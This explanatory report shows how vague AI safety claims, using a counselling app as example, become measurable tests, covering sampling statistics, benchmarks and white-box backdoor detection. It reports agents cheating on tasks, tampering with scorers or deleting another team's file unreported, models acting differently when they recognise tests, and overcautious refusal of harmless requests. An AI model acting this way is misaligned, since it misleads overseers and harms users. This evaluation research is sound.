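> Our assistant has undergone rigorous safety testing and never encourages self-harm. As with any AI, it may occasionally give inappropriate answers.

The two sentences almost cancel out. Whatever the assistant does, the company can point to one of them. An outsider could check this version:

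> On 12 October 2026 we tested version 2.1 of the assistant, with the same instructions and filters as in the app. Two clinical psychologists wrote 200 opening messages from users at risk of self-harm, and we publish 150 of them with this card. Half ask for help with self-harm directly. The other half use a pretext, such as a novel or a school project, followed by up to ten scripted messages pressing for help. We ran each message 20 times. A conversation failed if the assistant approved of self-harm, described a method or helped to write a farewell note. A language model, named in the appendix with its instructions, graded all 4,000 conversations. The psychologists then read every conversation it had marked as a failure and 400 others. We found 6 failures in 2,000 direct conversations and 58 in 2,000 with a pretext. We tested only in English.

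| Item | What the checkable statement gives | What readers could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 2.1, with the app's instructions and filters | Whether the result applies to the product on sale |
| Test set | 200 messages, 150 of them public | Whether the questions were relevant and hard enough |
| Attack conditions | Pretexts and repeated pressure | That failures rise from 0.3% to 2.9% |
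| Number of trials | 20 per message, 4,000 in all | How much of the result could be chance |
| Failures | 6 and 58, with a definition | What the company counts as encouragement |
| Grader | A named model, with checks by two psychologists | Who judged the replies, and how reliably |
| Date | 12 October 2026 | Whether the company has changed the model since |

Attack conditions are especially easy to leave out, and they can change the result completely, as they did in the tests of Ash described earlier. A company with results under two sets of conditions could truthfully publish only the lower figure.

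Even the checkable statement omits useful details. It gives the total number of failures but not how they were spread across the messages. The 58 failures could come from three messages that nearly always make the assistant fail, or from 58 messages that each did so once. The company could probably fix the responses to three messages in a week, whereas scattered failures would suggest a more general weakness. The statement also leaves out the assistant's heritage, meaning the base model and any other model that wrote or scored its training examples. The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose has fields for heritage and for most of the items in the table.

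A dishonest company could invent every number, and an honest one could choose messages that were too easy. But anyone with the app could send it the 150 public messages and compare the results. Keeping the other 50 private lets the company notice if a later version has merely learned the published ones.

### Why a careful developer might publish little

Cost is one reason. Running 4,000 conversations on a model with 8 billion parameters should cost only a few dollars in computing, but the psychologists' time is expensive. At two minutes per conversation, each of them would need about 15 hours to read the 64 failures and 400 others, on top of the time spent writing the messages. The company would have to repeat much of this work for each new version. Mamirov and colleagues note that good documentation takes dedicated staff, and that developers face several templates with no agreed standard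 for what to include.

Transparency indexes also favour companies that have time to respond to them. One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report. Scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies responded to their first results, and AI21's rose by 19, but a startup with four engineers might not have responded at all.

Developers may also worry about being sued. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could increase a company's liability, and that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data. If a user of the counselling app were harmed, the family's lawyer could use the 58 failures to show that the company knew about the problem. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to publish the vague statement, although the word "never" is also risky.

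Users may not reward openness either. Someone choosing between an app advertised as one that "never encourages self-harm" and one reported to fail in 2.9% of difficult conversations will probably choose the first, even if its developer never ran a test. The lack of a link between downloads and documentation is consistent with this but does not prove it, since people choose models for many other reasons. Business customers may demand more openness. The top three companies in the index by Wan and colleagues all sell mainly to businesses. However, another company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that serve businesses.

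A thin model card therefore leaves a developer's claims unsupported, but it is weak evidence that the developer was careless. A customer can learn more by asking for the seven items in the table. A developer that can't supply most of them within a day or two probably hasn't tested much.

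## How can a claim of alignment be turned into a test?

An outsider who gets only a vague safety statement from the counselling company can still test the assistant through its app. But "never encourages self-harm" is not specific enough to test, so the tester first has to decide which behaviour counts as a failure, which users and situations the claim covers, what failure rate would refute it, how hard an adversary may try to cause a failure, and who grades the replies.

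### Five decisions behind the word "never"

The word "encourages" could cover many kinds of reply. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) sorts harmful replies to people in crisis into nine types. Some, such as glorifying self-harm or giving instructions for it, are clearly encouragement. Another type is playing down the user's distress, which few people would call encouragement. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) also fail chatbots for omissions, such as not asking about safety after a teenager hints at suicide. An assistant that misses every such hint could still satisfy the company's claim.

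An assistant could also satisfy the claim by being unhelpful. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 models in *aiXamine* and warn that a model can score 99.3 for safety while refusing one in three harmless requests. A counselling assistant that answers every mention of sadness with a hotline number would never encourage self-harm. The test therefore needs some messages from people who are sad but not at risk, with a separate count of unhelpful replies.

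Results also depend on who is talking to the assistant and how they react to it. *SAFE-Teen* expands 106 clinician-written scenarios about users aged 13 to 17 into 983 versions that differ in how much the teenager discloses, whether they accept help, and what they do when the chatbot refuses something. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. When the teenager pushed back against a refusal, failure rates on diagnosing mental illness, advising on medication and helping with substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, an increase that a test ending at the first refusal would miss.

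The chatbot's instructions mattered even more. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria with no extra instructions, and 24.9% when a system prompt stated the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first. (Both figures are high partly because a scenario counted as a failure if even one version of it went badly.) The tester should therefore use the app as customers get it, with its own instructions and filters.

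"Never" means a failure rate of zero. A more realistic claim needs to state a failure rate and its denominator. Suppose the company's users hold a million conversations a month and, as in the random sample from Ash, about 1% involve suicide or self-harm. If the assistant fails in 0.3% of those 10,000 conversations, 30 go wrong every month. The company could truthfully report this as 0.3% of conversations with people at risk or as 0.003% of all conversations. The second figure looks better, but the first is more relevant to the people the claim is about. The unit matters too, since a 0.1% chance of failure per reply adds up to about 2% over a conversation with 20 replies.

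Deniz and colleagues assume an attacker who can't see inside the model but can send unlimited queries, and who succeeds if any reply is unsafe. Hardly any model could meet a "never" claim against such an attacker. If an attack works once in a thousand attempts, someone who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of success. For a counselling app, the more relevant adversary is a distressed user who rephrases a request a few times or pretends to be writing a novel. The base model's resistance to attack is a poor guide to the app's. Deniz and colleagues found that one way of training a model on another model's outputs cut its robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6, even though the base architecture was the same.

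Finally, someone has to grade the replies. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations on a detailed form. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and an AI grader using the same form agreed with their consensus at 0.81. This is encouraging, although the clinicians and most of the researchers work for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark. Mock and colleagues' AI grader matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 judgements, but most of these were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 that scored a reply, agreement was only 0.66.

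| Decision | What "never encourages self-harm" leaves open | A version that someone could test |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Whether playing down distress or polishing a farewell note counts | The assistant approves of self-harm, describes a method or helps to write a farewell note |
| Users and situations | Age, language, level of risk, length of conversation | English-speaking adults who mention self-harm, in conversations of up to 20 exchanges |
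| Failure rate | Whether any failure is tolerable | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 such conversations |
| Adversary | Any effort at all | The user may invent a pretext and press for help up to ten times |
| Grader | Anyone | An AI grader with published instructions; clinicians read everything it flags and a random sample of the rest |

### Refuting and confirming

Testers can disprove a claim that a model never misbehaves by finding one conversation in which it does, but they can't confirm the claim however many conversations they test. A tester who finds a bad conversation should record the model version, the settings and the full transcript so that others can try to reproduce it.

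This asymmetry weakens once the company replaces "never" with a rate, because one failure in 5,000 conversations is compatible with a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares pairs of harm rates, one double the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a single failure in 520 prompts favours the lower one, since a rate of 1% would produce about five failures. If they are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, 520 prompts without a failure are almost no evidence either way, and a single failure provides about 26 times as much evidence. Clean results are therefore strong evidence only when failures would be common.

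### The rule of three

Suppose each conversation fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* conversations in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

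If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So when *n* tests produce no failures, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

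| Clean, independent conversations | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A company that has run 300 conversations without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, or 10,000 in a million, though the true rate could be far lower or even zero. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 conversations without a failure. This limit is not specific to AI. Very small failure probabilities take very many trials to demonstrate, a point *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces back to work from 1993.

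The calculation still works if there are a few failures. The 3 becomes about 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two, so the company could still support "fewer than 1 in 1,000" with one failure in 4,700 conversations.

For a small model, reading the test conversations is a bigger obstacle than generating them. If 4,000 conversations cost a few dollars to generate, 300,000 cost a few hundred, plus the cost of simulating the users. A clinician who spent two minutes on each of the 300,000 would need 10,000 hours.

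The rule also treats all failures alike, although a developer can often fix the kinds it has already seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind of failure. The method builds on the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. Ecologists use it to estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to an unseen species. If 2,000 conversations turned up six kinds of failure that each occurred only once, the chance of a new kind in the next conversation would be roughly 0.3%.

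Li and colleagues' version also lets a developer check the bound after every trial and stop as soon as it is low enough. Doing that with an ordinary bound gives false confidence, because the developer may have stopped when the bound was low by chance.

### When trials are not independent

The counselling company's invented test ran each of 100 direct messages 20 times. If all 2,000 conversations had been clean, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate. But repeated runs of the same message tend to give similar results. If the app always picks the most likely next word, the 20 runs may even be identical, and then the company has only 100 independent trials and an upper bound of 3%.

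Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of conversations by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per message and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 20 runs per message and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 2,000 conversations count as about 690 independent ones. Using that smaller number raises the bound to roughly 0.4%. Kaur treats this kind of substitution as a rough approximation. If the test finds no failures, *ρ* can't be estimated from the results, because they are all the same. A cautious tester would therefore count messages instead of conversations.

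Large tests can have the same problem. The 32,555 conversations in *SAFE-Teen* all came from 106 scenarios, and many share their opening exchanges, so they amount to far fewer independent trials. Trials by human attackers are also easy to miscount. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting from scratch, with a different person or at least no memory of the first attempt.

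### From the test to real use

Even many independent trials only support a conclusion about conversations like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. Real attacks may look more like the test prompts than these queries do, but no large public collection of attacks exists to check this.

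OpenAI has measured how much this matters. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to predict whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. Prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before gave the right direction 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Replaying the openings of ordinary user conversations and letting the new model write the next reply was right 92% of the time on the same kinds of misbehaviour. (Both figures leave out kinds whose frequency barely changed.)

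A startup has no such logs before launch, and outsiders never have them. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates of how often each problem occurs were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. That is good enough for a rough estimate of common problems. But a sample of ordinary chats will probably contain few conversations about self-harm, so the company would also need clinicians to write some. Simulated users are an imperfect substitute for real ones. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians gave them mixed marks for realism.

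**Tests in the training data.** If a model has seen the test during training, a good score may only show that it remembers the answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, lists this contamination among the main reasons to distrust high scores. A derivative model inherits any contamination from its base model, often without the derivative's maker knowing. A dishonest company could also slip its 150 public test messages, with ideal replies, into 50,000 training transcripts. The 50 private messages, if equally hard, would expose this if the assistant failed in, say, 8% of conversations that start from them but only 1% of those that start from public messages. Rewording or translating the public messages is another easy check.

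**Selective reporting.** If the assistant's true failure rate is 1%, a test of 300 independent conversations has about a 5% chance of finding no failures. A company that repeats the test 20 times has a 63% chance of at least one run with no failures, and it could publish only that one. Readers can't detect this unless the company announced its plan in advance or reports every run. Even without selective reporting, published results often omit basic statistical information. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Kaur checked nine safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

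AI graders agreed well with clinicians on conversations without deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and found that under attack the graders often did little better than chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. Bad counselling is probably closer to bad financial advice than to explicit violence, since a harmful reply can sound warm and reasonable.

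Small grading errors become serious when failures are rare. If the assistant fails once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 300,000 should contain about three failures. A grader that wrongly flags just 0.1% of good conversations would add about 300 false alarms. Clinicians could read all the flagged transcripts in a day or two, so false alarms are manageable. Missed failures are worse, because nobody reads them unless the company also checks a random sample of the conversations that passed.

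### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Large models are good at spotting tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

Smaller models are much worse at this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on a similar task, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored close to 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, and humans scored 0.819. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size as the counselling company's model, scored 0.644. Its score fell to 0.491 on prompts where exam-like formatting no longer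 gave the purpose away, so it had mostly been recognising the format.

Studies disagree on how a model's size affects its ability to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that this ability grows steadily with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked at more sizes within each model family and found no such simple relationship. Nayan and colleagues saw only a weak effect of size and a larger one from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Fine-tuning a base model into an assistant might therefore make it better at recognising tests.

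Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests and 13.2% of those with a note warning that a grader would assess the reply. Compliance was lower still, at 12.2%, with a note that the situation was real, so these models weren't simply behaving well for an examiner. Some models showed much larger effects. In Qwen2-7B, calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points. The kind of test a model recognizes may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when its written reasoning treated a prompt as a test of ability rather than of safety.

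Reading the transcripts is a poor way to catch this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In all six, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from real chats better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test gave no sign that the model had noticed it was being tested. The counselling company's tester could instead write messages the way real users do, then run each one with and without cues that it is a test. If the failure rates differ, the clean result probably won't carry over to the app.

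### Conduct and goals

All of these tests measure what the model does in particular situations. Some developers also make claims about what the model wants or why it acts as it does. One counselling assistant might learn to protect its users while another learns to write whatever graders approve of. The two will give the same replies whenever both aims call for the same reply, which may include every message in the test. A tester can look for situations where the aims call for different replies, but can only try a finite number of them.

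No behavioural test can settle whether a model "has no hidden goals", "truly cares about its users" or "would act the same if nobody could check". To test the last claim, a tester would have to make the model believe it is unobserved, and could never be certain of having succeeded. Tests can still provide evidence against such claims, for example if an assistant gives worse advice whenever it reads that nobody keeps a record of the chat. But a bad reply doesn't prove that a model has a bad goal, particularly if the model is small, because it may have misunderstood the user.

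The model's written reasoning gives some further evidence. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on the model stating its intent in its reasoning, which future models may not do. Models' replies also don't always match their stated plans. Mock and colleagues examined chatbots' reasoning and found that when the chatbots noticed a risk and planned every step the criterion required, an AI grader still failed 14% of their replies.

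White-box tests can go further, but they do not identify a model's goal either. Nayan and colleagues altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B along the direction that separates tests from real use, and the success rate of harmful requests changed by 7.5 percentage points. The model became safer when they pushed it towards "real use" and riskier when they pushed it towards "test", which is the opposite of what one would expect from a model that behaves well only under observation. The experiment shows that the distinction affects the model's behaviour, but it does not show what the model's goal is.

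The counselling company's claim is about conduct, so its testers can leave most of this aside. If the company also advertised an assistant that "truly cares about you", they would have to ask what a caring assistant does. One testable answer is that it doesn't try to replace the user's friends or doctor. In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots given no special instructions failed the criterion on emotional dependence 54% of the time.

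## What can outsiders learn by testing a model themselves?

The tests an outsider can run depend on what the developer makes available. Most products offer only a chat window or an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, and a few also publish the training data and code.

| Type of claim | Chat window or API | Downloadable weights | Weights, training data and code |
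|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Yes, for the service as it runs that day | Yes, for a fixed version, but without the product's own instructions and filters | Yes, and testers can look for the examples that taught a behaviour |
| Process | Hardly at all | Partly, because the weights show what fine-tuning changed | Yes for the training steps, no for red-teaming or safety reviews |
| Origin | Only if the model recites something it should never have seen | Often the parent model, seldom the data | Mostly, if the published data is complete |
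| Organisation | No | No | No |
| Values | Yes, against a written standard | Yes, against a written standard | Yes, and testers can read the examples meant to teach the values |

The counselling company sells an app and keeps its fine-tuned weights private, so an outsider can download the base model and examine it in detail but can only chat with the assistant that people use.

### Testing through a chat window or an API

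A chat window lets outsiders test the finished product, including the company's instructions and filters. An API makes it practical to send thousands of messages and often lets the tester control the instructions. If an app has no API, the tester has to type the messages by hand or automate the app, which its terms of use may forbid.

The aiXamine platform shows how much black-box testing can cover. Deniz and colleagues used it to run 46 tests, in nine groups, on 121 models. They reached closed models through APIs with the providers' content filters on, and ran open-weight models on their own machines. They sent nearly every prompt once, with randomness turned off, and converted the results to scores out of 100. The reports are public, and anyone can submit another model.

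Open-weight models did well overall. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 80.0, level with Claude 4.5 and just behind GPT-5 at 81.8. But the overall scores conceal large differences:

| Open-weight model | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.4 | 73.6 | 85.3 | 69.6 | 80.0 |
| Phi-4 | 99.0 | 56.8 | 86.3 | 84.2 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 98.8 | 78.7 | 52.7 | 74.9 |
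| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.1 | 47.8 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 74.0 |

(Higher is better throughout. A high score on harmless requests means that the model seldom refused them.)

A company building on Llama 3.3 70B could truthfully advertise a safety score of 94.1 and leave out the model's score of 47.8 on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak score is itself an average over very different attacks. A model's best and worst jailbreak categories were 47 points apart on average, so resisting one style of attack is weak evidence that a model will resist another.

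A model's small size only partly excuses a poor result. In the Qwen3.5 family, the overall score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but only to 76.3 at 27 billion. Deniz and colleagues conclude that above roughly 4 billion parameters, how a developer trains a model for safety matters more than the model's size.

Their most striking result came from distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Llama 3.1 8B, the score for adversarial robustness fell from 56.9 to 2.6, the drop mentioned earlier. The test measures accuracy rather than refusals. It gives models ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, after someone has reworded the text to mislead them.

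Deniz and colleagues blame the low score on a form of distillation that makes the small model copy its teacher's exact wording, so that slight changes in the input disrupt it. They also found that the distilled model's internal activity had almost nothing in common with the original's. But the tasks have only two or three possible answers, and random guessing would score far above 2.6, so the model probably failed to give an answer in a form the scorer accepted. DeepSeek advises against turning randomness off for its distilled models because they can start repeating themselves endlessly. The distilled model may well be more brittle, but the test settings could account for much of the low score.

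All of aiXamine's tests are in English and use public datasets, which a developer could train on. To prevent this, Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models for security and safety, keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private. The tracker launched in December 2026 and has 17 benchmarks. It reports on 78 models, though not every model has been run on every benchmark.

One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

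Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. Having open weights is unlikely to be the main cause of cheating, since the two models that cheated most are both closed.

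The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance, but small differences in rank mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Outsiders can't judge whether the scenarios are fair when test items are private, so they have to rely on Gray Swan. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

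A startup can use the tracker to choose which of these models to build its agent on, but it can't advertise the model's score as the agent's, because different instructions, tools or fine-tuning could change how often the agent cheats. The score also comes from office and programming tasks, so it isn't evidence of how a counselling assistant would behave.

### Automated audits

Fixed lists of prompts miss failures that their writers didn't think of. Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for such failures automatically. The tester describes a situation in a sentence or two, such as a user who hints at self-harm and then asks for help with a farewell letter. An AI auditor plays the user, adapts to the replies, and can go back and try a different approach. A second AI model, the judge, scores the conversations for various kinds of misconduct and picks out the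 ones a person should read.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 scenario descriptions. Some models, playing employees, tried to report their company for wrongdoing even when its conduct was harmless, such as putting clean water into the sea. A standard list of harmful requests would be unlikely to reveal this behavior.

For the counselling app, an outsider could write twenty descriptions in an afternoon and read the worst conversations the next day. A bad reply would refute the company's claim, but the share of bad conversations would not show how often the app fails ordinary users, because the auditor deliberately looks for failures. A result with no bad replies would also be hard to interpret, since the auditor may be bad at imitating someone in distress.

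Garak, an older open-source tool, takes a simpler approach, running more than 30 kinds of ready-made attack on a model. Deniz and colleagues note that Garak has no calibrated measure of how often a model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refuses nearly everything could look very safe.

### Is the API serving the advertised model?

A tester who sends messages to an API usually assumes that the replies come from the advertised model. The provider may be running a compressed copy, which is cheaper to run, or a newer version under the old name. A reseller could pass requests to a different company's model. Some of these switches are fraud and others are routine cost-cutting, but in every case the published test results may describe a model that customers never use.

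A tester who can run the genuine weights can test whether an API serves the same model by comparing many replies from each, because each model has its own habits. Comparing single replies doesn't work, because most services choose words partly at random, so the same model answers the same question in different ways. Asking the model for its name is nearly useless, since models pick up other models' names from training data and a provider can instruct a model to give any name.

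Suppose that a prompt asks for a yes or a no, and the genuine model answers yes 60% of the time while a substitute does so 50% of the time. With 100 replies from each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points:

√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.07

A gap of 10 points is 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The tester therefore uses 25 such prompts, divides each gap by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up. If the two models are the same, the total should be about 25, and it will exceed 38 only 5% of the time. With the substitute, it would be about 76. So 2,500 very short API requests are enough to detect the switch.

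Longer replies need a different measure, because two replies of several sentences are almost never identical. The tester can use a formula that scores how similar two texts are and then calculate:

*D* = (average similarity among genuine replies) + (average similarity among API replies) − 2 × (average similarity between a genuine reply and an API reply)

If the API is serving the genuine model, *D* should be close to zero, because the API's replies resemble the genuine ones as much as they resemble each other. To see how large *D* can get by chance, the tester pools all the replies, splits them randomly into two groups, recalculates *D*, and repeats this a thousand times. If the original *D* is larger than 95% of these values, the two sources probably differ.

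Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten replies per prompt, it typically caught about 77% of the altered models they tried it on. They then applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released.

Hidden instructions, different conversation formatting or lower numerical precision could all cause a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't show what the provider did. Some of these causes may be harmless. A match can also mislead, because a dishonest provider that recognises the test could send those requests to the genuine model. To make this harder, the prompts should look like normal traffic. Stronger guarantees require special hardware or cryptography.

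If the weights are private, as the counselling company's are, the tester has no authentic copy of the model to compare with the app. The public base model is no substitute, because fine-tuning is supposed to make the app differ from it. The tester can still send a set of messages in October, save the replies, and send the same messages again in December. If *D* has grown by much more than chance would explain, the company has changed something, and its October test results may no longer apply.

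### Examining downloaded weights

Outsiders who download a model's weights know which model they are testing, and they can test it even if the developer objects. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it ran on its own servers from downloaded weights. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The centre is not neutral, since its parent department used the results to promote American AI. But anyone, including DeepSeek, can test the same weights and dispute the figures.

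Testers with access to the weights can also run white-box tests. These are especially informative for a derivative model, because testers can compare it directly with its base. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) presents a method that shows what fine-tuning changed without the fine-tuning data.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains large grids of numbers called weight matrices. The method works as follows:

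1. Take two particular matrices from each layer of the fine-tuned model and subtract the same matrices in the base model. The result, Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base), contains everything that fine-tuning did to that matrix, but it has millions of entries, and no one could read it directly.
2. Break Δ*W* into simple parts with a standard technique called singular value decomposition: Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … In each part, an input that resembles the pattern *v* now pushes the output in the direction *u*, with strength *σ*. The strongest parts come first.
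3. Keep the directions *u* from the 20 strongest parts of each matrix. That makes 40 per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers.
4. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For every word fragment, measure how closely the model's internal activity lines up with each direction, and record the highest and lowest values.
5. Flag any later conversation that falls outside this range, and widen the range to include it.
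6. To find out what a direction does, read the conversations that gave the most extreme values.

False alarms become rarer as the tester adds conversations. Among *n* conversations of the same general kind, each is equally likely to have the highest value for a given direction, so the latest has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new high and the same chance of setting a new low. With *t* directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,280 directions, 256,000 conversations are enough to keep the rate to 1%, and fewer are often enough because the values for many directions rise and fall together.

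Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors. A backdoor makes a model drop its safety rules when a message contains a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase. They also tested it on three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject, to see whether it would detect questions about that subject.

| Models | Conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
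|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, eight of nine set-ups | 93.3% to 100% | 0.2% to 0.7% |
| Backdoors, the remaining set-up | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Trained to block harmful content | 95.4% | 0.9% |

The paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100% for backdoors, which leaves out the weakest set-up. In a footnote, Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that that set-up's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary chats to stand out. They got a much better result with other words.

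Access to the weights made triggered requests much easier to detect. On five models with backdoors, the weight comparison caught at least 98.7% of triggered requests, while a leading black-box detector caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false alarm rate of 2%.

These figures are for a monitor that watches the model while people use it. Someone auditing a model before release is in a weaker position, because the method only reveals behaviour that occurs in the conversations the auditor runs, and it will miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. An auditor of a counselling model would therefore want to include many realistic counselling conversations.

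The comparison also can't reveal faults that the derivative inherited from its base, since these cancel out in the subtraction. It requires the base weights as well. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed fine-tuned weights without them, detection ranged from perfect for some models to little better than chance for others.

They also ran a million conversations through three well-known models to see what their developers had emphasised in fine-tuning. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. In a follow-up test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Only Qwen had directions related to politics, some of which responded to Chinese political essays. An auditor could look for similar traces when a developer describes its model as neutral, though a direction related to politics doesn't show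 which side the model takes.

White-box methods are less useful for checking origin claims. Comparing weights can often identify an undocumented parent model, because a derivative usually stays close to its base. But existing tests often do little better than guessing at whether a particular document was among the trillions of tokens used to train a base model. The clearest evidence comes when a model recites text that it could only have seen in training. For example, one of aiXamine's privacy tests checks whether models can reproduce email addresses from the Enron archive, a large collection of company emails that investigators made public.

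### Why a base model's results do not carry over

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to fit new examples. If none of those examples shows the model refusing a dangerous request, the training does nothing to preserve that behaviour, which may weaken unintentionally. Yet developers who fine-tune an existing model often have only the base model's test results to rely on.

In January 2026, Han and Takahashi (*Safety Direction Adapter*, 2026) collected the fine-tuned versions of four small base models on Hugging Face, filtered the model cards by keyword, and had a language model judge which ones documented the training data and any safety-related aims or measures. They did the same for Llama 3.1 8B, a base model of the size the counselling company uses.

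| Base model | Derivatives found | Card documents the training data | Card documents something about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,253 | 148 | 60 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 562 | 112 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 549 | 55 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 324 | 47 | 36 |
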